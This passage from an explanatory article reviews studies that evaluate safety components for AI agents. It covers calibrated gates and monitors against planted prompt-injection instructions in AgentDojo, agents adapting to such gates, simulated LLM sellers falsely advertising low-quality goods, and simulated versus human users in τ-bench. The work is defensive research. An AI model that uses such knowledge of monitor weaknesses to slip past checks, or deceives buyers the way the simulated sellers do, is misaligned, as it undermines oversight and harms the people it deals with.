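Calibrating a threshold for each role avoids this averaging but requires enough cases in every role. The calibration sets contained at most 22 credential fields, fewer than the 99 that a 1% limit requires. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee covers the pool as a whole, so credentials alone could exceed the limit. A high-probability guarantee for credentials would require about 300 fields, but the researchers had about 91 across all six models.

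The separate thresholds also stopped much more legitimate work. When the gate rejected every flagged call, agents completed an estimated 9.9% of tasks, compared with 27.4% for a single calibrated threshold and 35.1% with no defense. Restoring a trusted value in the flagged field, where one existed, raised the 9.9% to 25.2%. The estimates come from recorded runs, in which the agent could not try something else after a refusal.

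The researchers kept the thresholds fixed and changed the attacks or the model. Separate thresholds for each role kept target violations within the 2% limit in all eight changed conditions, while a single conformal threshold did so 57.5% of the time on average. Separate thresholds set without the conformal correction also met the limit every time, so the robustness came from treating the roles separately. The correction did help when the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions, raising compliance with the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

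In another test, Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four tool suites and tested on the fourth, which had different tools and field names. The conformal thresholds for each role met the limit in all 24 combinations of model and suite, and the worst violation rate was 1.5%. They still state that "the source conformal certificate does not extend to the held-out suite". The 24 results are good evidence about these suites and attacks, but they do not bound the violation rate in a new suite. The gate also changed or blocked 42.2% of harmless fields in this test.

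### What exchangeability requires

The average guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the next case is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. New tools, a new model or a new kind of fraud can break it.

The high-probability guarantee also needs the cases to be independent. If the company copied one fraud 299 times and the next fraud was another copy, the cases would be exchangeable but would contain only as much information as a single observation. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their data, where several fields can come from the same run.

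For an agent, the cases usually have to be whole tasks rather than single steps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step raises at least one false alarm in 40% of safe ten-step tasks, if the steps are independent. A 5% limit per step therefore doesn't prevent users from being interrupted in more than 5% of safe tasks.

Gao also shows that a guarantee calibrated on one part of a benchmark can fail on another. The monitors predicted whether an agent in AgentDojo would carry out a planted instruction. Gao used 100 calibration cases to set their thresholds for at most 10% false alarms, then tested them on different user tasks. Two monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of 75 test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have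 been about 0.2%.

On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 suitable calibration cases, too few to support even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, so the monitors never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, which is better than presenting it as a rate of zero.

### Agents that react to the gate

An agent that adapts to its gate breaks exchangeability even if the outside world stays the same. If the company calibrates its threshold on payments the agent proposed with no gate active, those payments don't represent what the agent proposes after a refusal. Sellers can also learn which messages get through.

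If the agent reacts to the gate only within a task, the tester can rerun complete tasks at each threshold and count how many end in a violation. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes this approach to choose when a robot should ask an expert for help. Each threshold then has its own runs, and a stricter threshold may no longer mean fewer violations. The tests in *Learn then Test* still apply because they don't assume that violations decrease as the threshold gets stricter.

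Reactions that carry over from one task to the next are harder to handle. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with the safest threshold and collect cases while it is in force. They then loosen it only as far as this condition allows, and repeat the process with new cases:

observed risk + margin for sampling error + allowance for the reaction ≤ α

The allowance is proportional to the change in the threshold, so the method assumes that a small change causes only a small reaction. The user has to estimate the size of that reaction from knowledge of the field. The researchers tested the method on loan default prediction, where gradual reactions are plausible. A fraudster who discovers a phrase that always passes could change the risk suddenly, and the allowance would then be too small.

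*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) continuously updates the evidence for each threshold in models that keep learning after deployment, such as a hospital assistant with weekly updates. Each threshold has a running score that rises when the outputs passing the gate contain fewer errors than the limit allows. The system uses a threshold only after its score reaches a level that is unlikely to be reached by luck at any point in the sequence. Under assumptions that include limited drift between updates, the error rate among released outputs stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as more outputs are released. This bound holds at every moment with a stated probability, whereas a guarantee about the long-run average would allow a cluster of early failures.

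The method needs a quick, reliable verdict on every released output. The hospital's assistant has automatic checks that provide one. But the purchasing company may learn of a fraud only weeks later, when the real seller asks to be paid, and by then the gate may have let many similar payments through.

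## Testing a marketplace rule on simulated buyers and sellers

Some safety components work by changing how the other side behaves. If a marketplace stops sellers' agents from asking what a buyer can afford, sellers may set different prices and buyers may accept different offers. Fixed tasks can't show this, so researchers let language models play both sides and compare the deals with and without the rule. Zhu and Chang ran an experiment like this on two rules for a simulated hotel market, then audited it. In their first version, the rules made the market better off with all three models, but most of the gain disappeared when they corrected a flaw in the design.

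### Welfare and the price of a room

Each simulated buyer has hidden values for a hotel room and for extras such as breakfast, a view or a late checkout. Let V be the value to the buyer of everything in the deal, C the seller's cost of providing it, p the price, and o the value of the buyer's best alternative, such as another hotel. If the two sides make a deal:

buyer surplus = V − p − o

seller profit = p − C

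welfare = buyer surplus + seller profit = V − C − o

All three are zero if there is no deal. The price cancels out of the last line. Suppose V is 200, C is 120 and o is 20. At a price of 170, the buyer gains 10 and the seller 50. At 150, each gains 30. Welfare is 60 either way, so the lower price only moves 20 from the seller to the buyer.

A price can still affect welfare if it changes whether the deal happens or what the deal includes. At a price of 190, this buyer would do better elsewhere and walk away, so welfare would be zero. If a study reports only buyer surplus, readers can't tell whether a rule lets such deals go through or only lowers prices.

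### Two rules and a new offer format

The information rule blocks questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, but lets the seller ask what the buyer needs. The conduct rule allows only essentials in the mandatory part of an offer and turns everything else into an optional extra. Zhu and Chang tested both rules together on 30 invented buyers, using three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. The same model played buyer and seller. The seller could ask questions for two rounds and then had to make an offer.

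The table shows the average change in welfare when both rules were on. The 95% intervals come from a paired bootstrap over the 30 buyers.

| Model size (parameters) | First version | Corrected version | Interval for corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

In the first version, a seller without the rules had to offer one package at one price, which the buyer could only accept or reject. A seller with the rules quoted a base price and a separate price for each extra, and software picked the best combination for the buyer. Adding the rules therefore also changed the offer format and how the choice was made.

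The format of an offer can raise welfare by itself. Suppose a buyer values a room at 180, breakfast at 10 and a view at 50, and has no alternative. The seller wants 160, 40 and 60 for them. The package costs 260 but is worth only 240 to the buyer, so there is no deal. If the seller lists the prices separately, the buyer takes just the room for 160. If the room costs the seller 100, welfare rises from 0 to 80, although the seller's prices are the same and neither rule has blocked anything.

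In the corrected version, every seller used the format with separate extras and every buyer used the same selection software. The conditions differed only in whether each of the two rules was switched on.

Zhu and Chang regard the corrected results as mixed and under-replicated, partly because each buyer negotiated only once in each condition. That objection is weaker for an average over 30 buyers, because the differences between buyers already include the random variation in single negotiations, so the confidence intervals account for it. The result for the 3-billion-parameter model is therefore reasonable evidence that the rules lowered welfare with that model in this simulation.

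The remaining gain for the 14-billion-parameter model depends on very few buyers. The share who made a deal rose from 0.77 to 0.90, or from 23 to 27 of the 30 buyers. Zhu and Chang calculate that the extra deals account for 18.3 of the 23.8 points. Each rule on its own slightly lowered welfare for this model, so the gain came from an interaction between the rules. They could detect it because they had run all four combinations of the rules. The two smaller models showed almost no interaction.

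### How to find this flaw in another study

A reader can start by listing every difference between the two conditions: the prompts, the message format, the code that reads the messages, the way an agent chooses among offers, the number of turns and the handling of unreadable answers. Any difference other than the rule itself could explain the result.

It also helps to imagine a case where the rule has nothing to block, such as the hotel buyer who wanted only a room. If the two versions would still behave differently, the comparison measures more than the rule. A tester can check this directly by adding a third condition that keeps all of the new software but disables the rule. Where the format and the rule can't be separated, Zhu and Chang recommend describing the format as part of the intervention.

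The trading format can have a large effect even when no safety rule is involved. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four simulated buyers and four simulated sellers fixed values and costs and changed only the way they traded. Each of four models played ten markets of five rounds under each format. When everyone submitted a sealed price and a program matched them, the agents achieved 88.6% of the possible welfare. When the program paired them at random and each side named one price, they achieved 56.4%. The format also changed how the gains were split, with buyers receiving 83.7% when sellers posted the prices but only 14.3% when buyers posted them.

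Even the ranking of the models depended on the format. With sealed prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible welfare and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8%. In a continuous auction, where agents arrived one at a time and could accept a standing offer, Gemini fell to 35.2% and Claude rose to 81.4%. Tests of the same marketplace rule may therefore give different results under different formats.

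### Running the four best cases again

Zhu and Chang took the four buyers who had gained most from the rules with the 14-billion-parameter model and ran new negotiations for them, three with the rules and three without.

| Buyer | Gain in the original single run | Average gain in the new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +251 | +83.7 |
| 2 | +191 | −68.3 |
| 3 | +270 | 0 |
| 4 | +204 | +135 |
| Mean | +229 | +37.6 |

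The four largest gains were partly luck, as the best threshold in a sweep is, so some decline was inevitable. The size of the decline shows how much luck there was, even at a temperature of only 0.2. In these runs, differences between repeated negotiations accounted for 49.9% of the variation in welfare, and the rules for 4.9%.

To calculate the uncertainty, Zhu and Chang averaged each buyer's three negotiations in each condition, took the difference between conditions, and resampled the four differences, one per buyer. Pairing individual runs would have given 12 differences and a narrower interval, but the data would still have come from only four buyers.

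The bootstrap interval for the mean runs from −34.2 to 109.3, which is probably too narrow because there are only four values to resample. A standard t interval, which allows for the small number of buyers, runs from about −105 to +181. Zhu and Chang also report p = 0.50 from a test that tries every combination of signs for the four gains. That result adds little, because with four buyers such a test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.125, however large the gains are.

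### Sellers told to seek profit

The two rules are meant to restrain sellers who exploit buyers, so testing them requires simulated sellers that pursue profit. Zhu and Chang tested whether theirs do by giving the 14-billion-parameter model three different seller instructions. They ran each instruction twice with each of three buyers.

| Instruction to the seller | Average profit | Seller's share of the gains | Probing questions per negotiation |
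|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the buyer | 25.8 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Act in self-interest (standard) | 57.5 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Press for profit | 33.8 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

When instructed to press for profit, the seller asked about five times as many questions of the kind that help a seller charge more, but it earned much less than the standard seller. Six negotiations per instruction are too few to show that pressure lowers profit in general. Zhu and Chang conclude only that they have no evidence that the prompt controls how hard the seller pursues profit.

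This kind of incentive check takes little enough work that a tester can run it before any test of a rule. The tester predicts how a stronger incentive will change the outcome, strengthens the incentive, and checks whether the outcome changes as predicted. For the purchasing agent, a simulated fraudster who earns more from a successful fraud should try harder to commit one.

### Scripted sellers as a positive control

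A positive control is a case where the tester already knows an effect should appear. If the experiment fails to detect that effect, a null result elsewhere is weak evidence that no effect exists. Zhu and Chang replaced the language model with two simple programs and ran each on 60 invented buyers.

The profit-maximizing program tries every offer and makes the one that earns the most. The wasteful program forces the package to include up to two extras that cost the seller more than they are worth to the buyer, unless the conduct rule prevents it. The levels below follow from the changes Zhu and Chang report and their finding that the profit-maximizing seller leaves buyers with no surplus.

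| Seller | Buyer surplus | Seller profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing, no rules | 0 | 169.1 | 169.1 |
| Wasteful, no rules | 0 | 125.9 | 125.9 |
| Either, with both rules | 44.0 | 100.6 | 144.6 |

The two rules lower welfare by 24.5 with the profit-maximizing seller and raise it by 18.7 with the other seller. The profit-maximizing seller can charge each buyer the full value of the deal, so its profit equals total welfare, and it earns the most by including exactly the extras that are worth more than they cost. Welfare is therefore already as high as possible without the rules, and they can only reduce it, by preventing some deals or leaving worthwhile extras out of others.

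Buyers gain 44.0 in both cases, so measuring only buyer surplus would have made the rules look equally beneficial with either seller. A marketplace might still want the rules for the buyers' sake when total welfare falls, but it should make that trade-off knowingly.

The positive control shows that the experiment can detect a welfare gain when sellers waste money in a way the rules prevent. It does not show whether real sellers' agents waste money this way, and neither program is meant to be a realistic seller.

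### Four checks and two verdicts

Zhu and Chang turn these lessons into four checks that a simulation should pass before anyone uses it to judge a rule.

| Check | Requirement | Verdict on the hotel study |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive validity | Agents respond to their stated goals in the predicted direction | Inconclusive |
| Protocol isolation | Only the rule differs between conditions | First version invalid, corrected version passes |
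| Stochastic stability | The effect is large enough to stand out from the variation between repeated runs | Inconclusive |
| Complete accounting | The study reports completed deals, buyer surplus, seller profit and welfare together | Passes |

"Invalid" means that a known flaw, such as the change of format, rules out the intended interpretation. "Inconclusive" means that the question makes sense but can't be answered with the data. Neither verdict means that the rules have no effect, and passing one check doesn't make up for failing another. Zhu and Chang therefore draw no conclusion about whether the rules work in the hotel market.

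The audit covers only one model family in three fairly small sizes, all compressed to use less memory, and newer models may follow a profit instruction better. The same model played both sides, which may have made negotiations more cooperative than they would be between agents belonging to strangers. Pairing models from different families would be an easy way to test this. The repeated runs cover only four buyers, whom the researchers chose after seeing the results, so the runs can reveal instability but can't be used to estimate the average effect.

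The invented buyers may also have made the rules look less useful than they are. Forty-three of the 60 buyers had an alternative with negative value, so they had reason to accept almost any offer. Sellers had only two rounds of questions, which gave them little opportunity to extract the information that the information rule protects.

### A deposit against false advertising

The same checks are useful for reading *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much more impressive result. The researchers simulated an online marketplace with GPT-4o playing ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and could advertise either as high-quality. In one market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a "truth warrant", a deposit that goes to the buyer if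 the advertised quality proves false. The researchers ran each market five times.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality goods sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality goods sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality goods sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Seller profit (dollars) | 1,234.0 | 1,625.4 |
| Buyer surplus (dollars) | 776.0 | 1,485.4 |

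False sales fell by 31.8 per run. Lei and colleagues report standard deviations of 21.5 and 9.4, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 58 for the fall. The five runs therefore suggest that the deposit reduced deception in this simulation, but they are too few to estimate the size of the reduction precisely.

Welfare rose from 2,010 to 3,111 dollars. An honest sale creates 8 dollars of welfare if the good is high-quality and 2 if it is low-quality, split equally between buyer and seller. A false sale also creates 2, but the seller gains 6 and the buyer loses 4. The drop in false sales therefore mainly reduced the transfer from buyers to sellers. Nearly all of the additional welfare came from the 149 extra high-quality goods. Sellers also spent about 92% of their production budget, compared with 64% in the market with ratings only.

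These unit values reproduce the reported profit and surplus exactly if no seller ever lost a deposit. In that case, the effect must have come from what the sellers expected or from the wording of their prompts. The prompts in the deposit market explained the penalty and told sellers that honest advertisers keep all their profits. Agents can't respond to a rule they don't know about, so the prompts had to include some explanation. But a third market with the same text and a one-cent deposit would help separate the effect of the money from that of the wording.

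The sellers also seem to fail the incentive check. Their instructions gave profit as their only objective, and buyers bought every item on sale. Lei and colleagues show that under these conditions sellers profit most by making only low-quality goods and advertising all of them as high-quality. That would have earned the ten sellers 5,400 dollars per run, more than three times what they made in either market. The sellers couldn't be sure that everything would sell, since their prompts warned that buyers had limited budgets. Still, their behavior can't show how sellers who maximize profit would respond to a deposit.

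Everything sold at a fixed price, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's income. Lei and colleagues kept demand unlimited to isolate the sellers' decisions. The study therefore compares a deposit with a rating system that carries no penalty, whereas poor ratings on a real platform can drive buyers away.

Other changes to the simulation mattered at least as much as the deposit. The researchers also ran both markets with a channel that let sellers exchange messages, starting with one about rising fees, a price war or a debt payment. With this channel, false sales in the market with ratings only fell from 45.8 per run to between 7.4 and 9.8. The deposit then added only 150 to 230 dollars of welfare, compared with 1,101 without the channel. In runs that also questioned sellers about their intentions, the market with ratings only had 131.6 false listings per run. Average welfare was higher with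 the deposit in every comparison, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on details of the simulation unrelated to deposits.

### A risk gate on artificial and real prices

In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) switched off a risk gate in a simulated trading system. The gate limits how much of the portfolio can go into one asset and how much the agent can trade at once. In the main comparison, the agent follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Xue ran this agent on 30 artificial price histories, each generated from a different seed, and then on real prices for the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether from May 2021 to May 2026. The table also shows the portfolio's largest drop from a peak, which a risk gate is meant to limit.

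| Prices | Return with gate | Return without | Largest drop with gate | Largest drop without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 artificial histories (average) | 40.6% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Real, 2021–2026 | 13.6% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| Real, 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| Real, 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| Real, 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| Real, 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

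On the artificial prices, the 95% intervals for the return are 38.5% to 42.6% with the gate and 44.0% to 49.1% without it. These intervals don't overlap, so the experiment clearly shows that the gate lowers returns on prices from this generator. But over the five years of real prices, the gate raised the return.

The shorter periods suggest why. The gate improved returns in 2021–2023, when holding the three assets would have lost 34%, and reduced them in the other three periods, when holding the assets made money. The periods overlap, so they don't count as four independent tests, but they show that the gate's effect depends on the market. On the artificial prices, the agent avoided nearly all losses even without the gate, so the gate had very little to prevent.

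Xue also generated 120 artificial markets with different levels of volatility, trends and sudden jumps, but this variety didn't reveal the problem. The gate again lowered the return, by an average of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 5.9). Two language models that traded on a year of real prices also earned less with the gate, but each version was run only once, so those results may be noise.

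### Why more seeds cannot repair a wrong simulator

Let b be the difference between the effect that a simulator would show after infinitely many runs and the effect in the real market. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured effect between seeds. With n independent seeds:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

More seeds shrink only the second term. With 3,000 seeds, 100 times as many as Xue used, the interval for the return with the gate would narrow from about ±2 points to about ±0.2, but it would still apply only to the artificial market. If the gate's true effect were the 6.1-point gain seen on five years of real prices, the simulator's estimate of a 5.9-point loss would be wrong by 12 points with any number of seeds. Those five years are only one history, so they don't establish the true effect either.

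A narrower interval can be more misleading than a wide one. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a survey question to which 40% of people would answer yes, but a language model simulating those people answers yes 60% of the time. The table applies the textbook 95% interval to this example.

| Simulated answers | Typical interval | Chance that it contains the true 40% |
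|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | 75% |
| 25 | 41% to 79% | 47% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | Almost none |

With ten simulated answers, the interval usually includes the true value only because it is so wide, but with a thousand it is narrow and almost certainly misses the true value. Huang and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with normally distributed answers, that if the simulator's average is off at all, the usual 95% interval includes the true value less than 95% of the time at every sample size.

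Their remedy is to limit the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to cover the simulator's typical error. They find the limit by comparing simulated and human answers to similar questions. For GPT-4o on opinion questions, the limit corresponds to about 58 real respondents. A marketplace could set a limit the same way if it had simulated several earlier rules and measured their effects on real buyers and sellers. Without those measurements, it can estimate σ from its own runs but cannot estimate b.

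## Simulated users compared with people

To measure a simulator's error, a tester has to replace the simulated users with real people and compare the results. Researchers have done this most directly for customer service, where a person can play the customer without any change to the agent.

### A language model as the customer

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used benchmark for customer service agents, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or just the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policies and use tools to change the order. A program then checks whether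 the final database matches the single correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer any required information.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) both replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the automatic scoring.

| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
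|---|---|---|
| People | 451, all in the United States | About 340 in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks given to people | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail only |
| Conversations with people | 495 | About 1,400 |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Agent success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Agent success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

Both agents are well behind current ones, so their success rates are out of date. The gaps between people and simulators are more informative.

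### How simulated customers behave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared people with 31 simulators on measures such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If the simulator's figure is s and the human figure is h, the similarity score is:

100 × 2 × (the smaller of s and h)/(s + h)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. An index from 0 to 100 combines many such scores with measures of agent success and customer ratings. On this index, different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

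Simulated customers tended to give information early. In one retail task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave just a name and postal code when asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. Across a set of 50 tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in the first two messages, while GPT-5-mini wrote 43%.

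GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. On the 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini never did. People also pushed back more bluntly when the agent made a mistake, while simulators more often apologized or politely suggested something else. The evidence on pushback is weaker because the software counted certain words in all messages, not only in replies to errors. The pattern also varied by model, since GPT-4o changed its approach more often than people did, but GPT-5-mini did so less often on the 50 tasks.

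Asking a simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. Instructions to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration made GPT-5-mini less polite and less forthcoming early on, as intended. But the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### The effect on agent success

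The agent's success rate was up to 14 percentage points higher with simulated customers than with people, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 20 points if all the conversations are independent. This gap partly reflects luck because it is based on the highest of 31 results, 77.8%, but most of the general-purpose simulators also gave higher success rates than people did. The four models trained specifically to imitate people gave lower rates, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions.

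The true gap may be larger, because the researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which participants made too little effort or ignored their instructions, and some real customers behave the same way.

A simulator can give realistic success rates even if it doesn't talk like a person. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across the levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap was 8.1 points, the same as the gap between different groups of people, although its index of 60.3 was among the lowest. GPT-5.1 had a much better index, 73.5, but a gap of 17.2 points. A tester who needs realistic success rates should therefore check them directly and not rely on how natural the conversation sounds.

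The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Agent success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact size of this 9-point difference is uncertain, because the 95% interval with three runs of each is about 1 to 17 points, and the difference is the largest of six possible comparisons. Even so, a report should always name the user model, because changing it could easily hide a safety component's effect or be mistaken for one.

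### Ratings from people and from simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also had people and language models rate the agent using the same survey. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

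People's judgments of success were nearly unrelated to the automatic score. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check and in about 67% of those that passed. One reason is that the check passes an agent that correctly refuses a request, which many customers would not call a success. The benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and scoring. Customers' ratings are a poor measure of safety, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids.

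### Difficulty, dialect and country

Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs succeeded, from none to all. On tasks with 0% simulated success, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants (roughly 24% to 39%, if the conversations are independent). On tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with only 39.0% (31% to 47%).

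Part of the first gap is probably a statistical artifact, because the researchers used the same simulated results to choose the tasks and to make the comparison. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, new runs with the same simulator would succeed about 14% of the time on tasks that had failed five times, and about 57% of the time on tasks at the 60% level. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks but very little of the gap at 60%. With only three tasks at each level, the pattern may also depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

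The same problem affects one of their follow-up experiments. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. Under the same assumption about true success rates, about 11 would have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same.

The researchers then compared groups of participants by age and by dialect or country. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, who each did four tasks. The last column shows the average gap between simulated and human success across the six levels, in percentage points.

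| Participants | Agent success | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in agent success between the two US dialects is well supported (p < 0.001 after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty), with a rough 95% interval of 5 to 18 percentage points. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), but the AAVE group at that age had only 22 people.

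Simulated users matched AAVE speakers and Indian participants least well, but the result for India is much less certain. Seshadri and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gaps, and with 40 people even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of about 5 points, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The 3-point difference between India and Kenya could easily be chance. Differences in agent success between countries were not significant either.

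Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that simulation made the agent look better overall, but they differ on the details. Seshadri and colleagues found that people and simulators wrote messages of similar length, and that simulators asked questions more often (18.8% of messages, against 9.8% for people). They also found that simulation could make the agent look worse on hard tasks. The two studies used different agents, tasks and definitions of difficulty, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

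The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the human ones. People caused failures more often than simulated users did, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only simulated failures might therefore fix the agent's tool calls and overlook its trouble with unclear requests.

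### Simulated shoppers with a shopping assistant

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could imitate particular individuals. Forty people each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of each person, including their shopping habits and personality, and had it repeat the tasks.

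The simulated shoppers had an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, for matching people's decisions on whether to buy something. Every participant chose a product, so a program that always bought something would have scored 1. Only one in 80 pairs (1.3%) of a simulated shopper and a person chose the same product. The simulated shoppers also looked at more recommendations than people did and followed different sequences of steps.

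The simulated shoppers' survey ratings did not differ significantly from people's on most questions, although people were more satisfied with what they had chosen. With 40 participants, this doesn't establish that the ratings are equivalent. Sun and colleagues recommend treating simulated ratings as "directional signals", but their data don't support this, because the study tested only one assistant and so can't show whether simulated shoppers would prefer the better of two.

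### The case for simulation

Simulated users are still useful despite these limits. They cost little to run, and a tester can repeat the same conversation hundreds of times after every change to the code. People get tired, learn from earlier tasks and can't repeat a conversation as if it were new. A simulator also helps find faults, because an agent that breaks a rule with an easy customer has a problem whatever real customers are like.

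Zhou, Sun and colleagues defend simulation for fast, repeatable experiments. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This is sensible, but it assumes that comparisons are more reliable than absolute scores.

### Whether a difference survives

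Let e₀ be the simulator's error on a score without a safety component, and e₁ its error on the same score with the component. The simulator's error on the component's effect is then:

b = e₁ − e₀

If a simulator makes the agent look 14 points better than it is both with and without the component, the errors cancel and the measured effect is correct. They don't cancel if the component changes how much the result depends on the user. Suppose the purchasing company adds a rule that the agent must ask the employee to confirm the seller's account number. A simulated employee may check the number carefully every time, while a real one may just click "yes", in which case simulation would exaggerate the rule's benefit. Simulation should give a more accurate estimate for a filter that screens sellers' messages and never involves the employee.

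Neither τ-bench study can show whether the errors cancel, because each tested only one agent with people. Other studies have compared several systems, but none added or removed a safety component.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four chat models and rank them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in the same order as the people did. When the simulated users instead read the people's own conversations, they reversed the top two models, which people had rated only about 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The simulation predicted individual preferences poorly. Simulated users picked the same favorite as the person they were playing 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

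In this experiment, the simulated users ranked whichever model came first in their prompt best 44.9% of the time, and whichever came last only 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias affected all four models equally, but with a fixed order it could have decided the ranking.

Simulators were less reliable with agents that produce work such as apps and documents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The simulator that best matched the users' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as people and 6 in the opposite order. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and ranking put about 10 pairs in the opposite order.

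One example shows how a simulated user can miss a real difference between agents. A user asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

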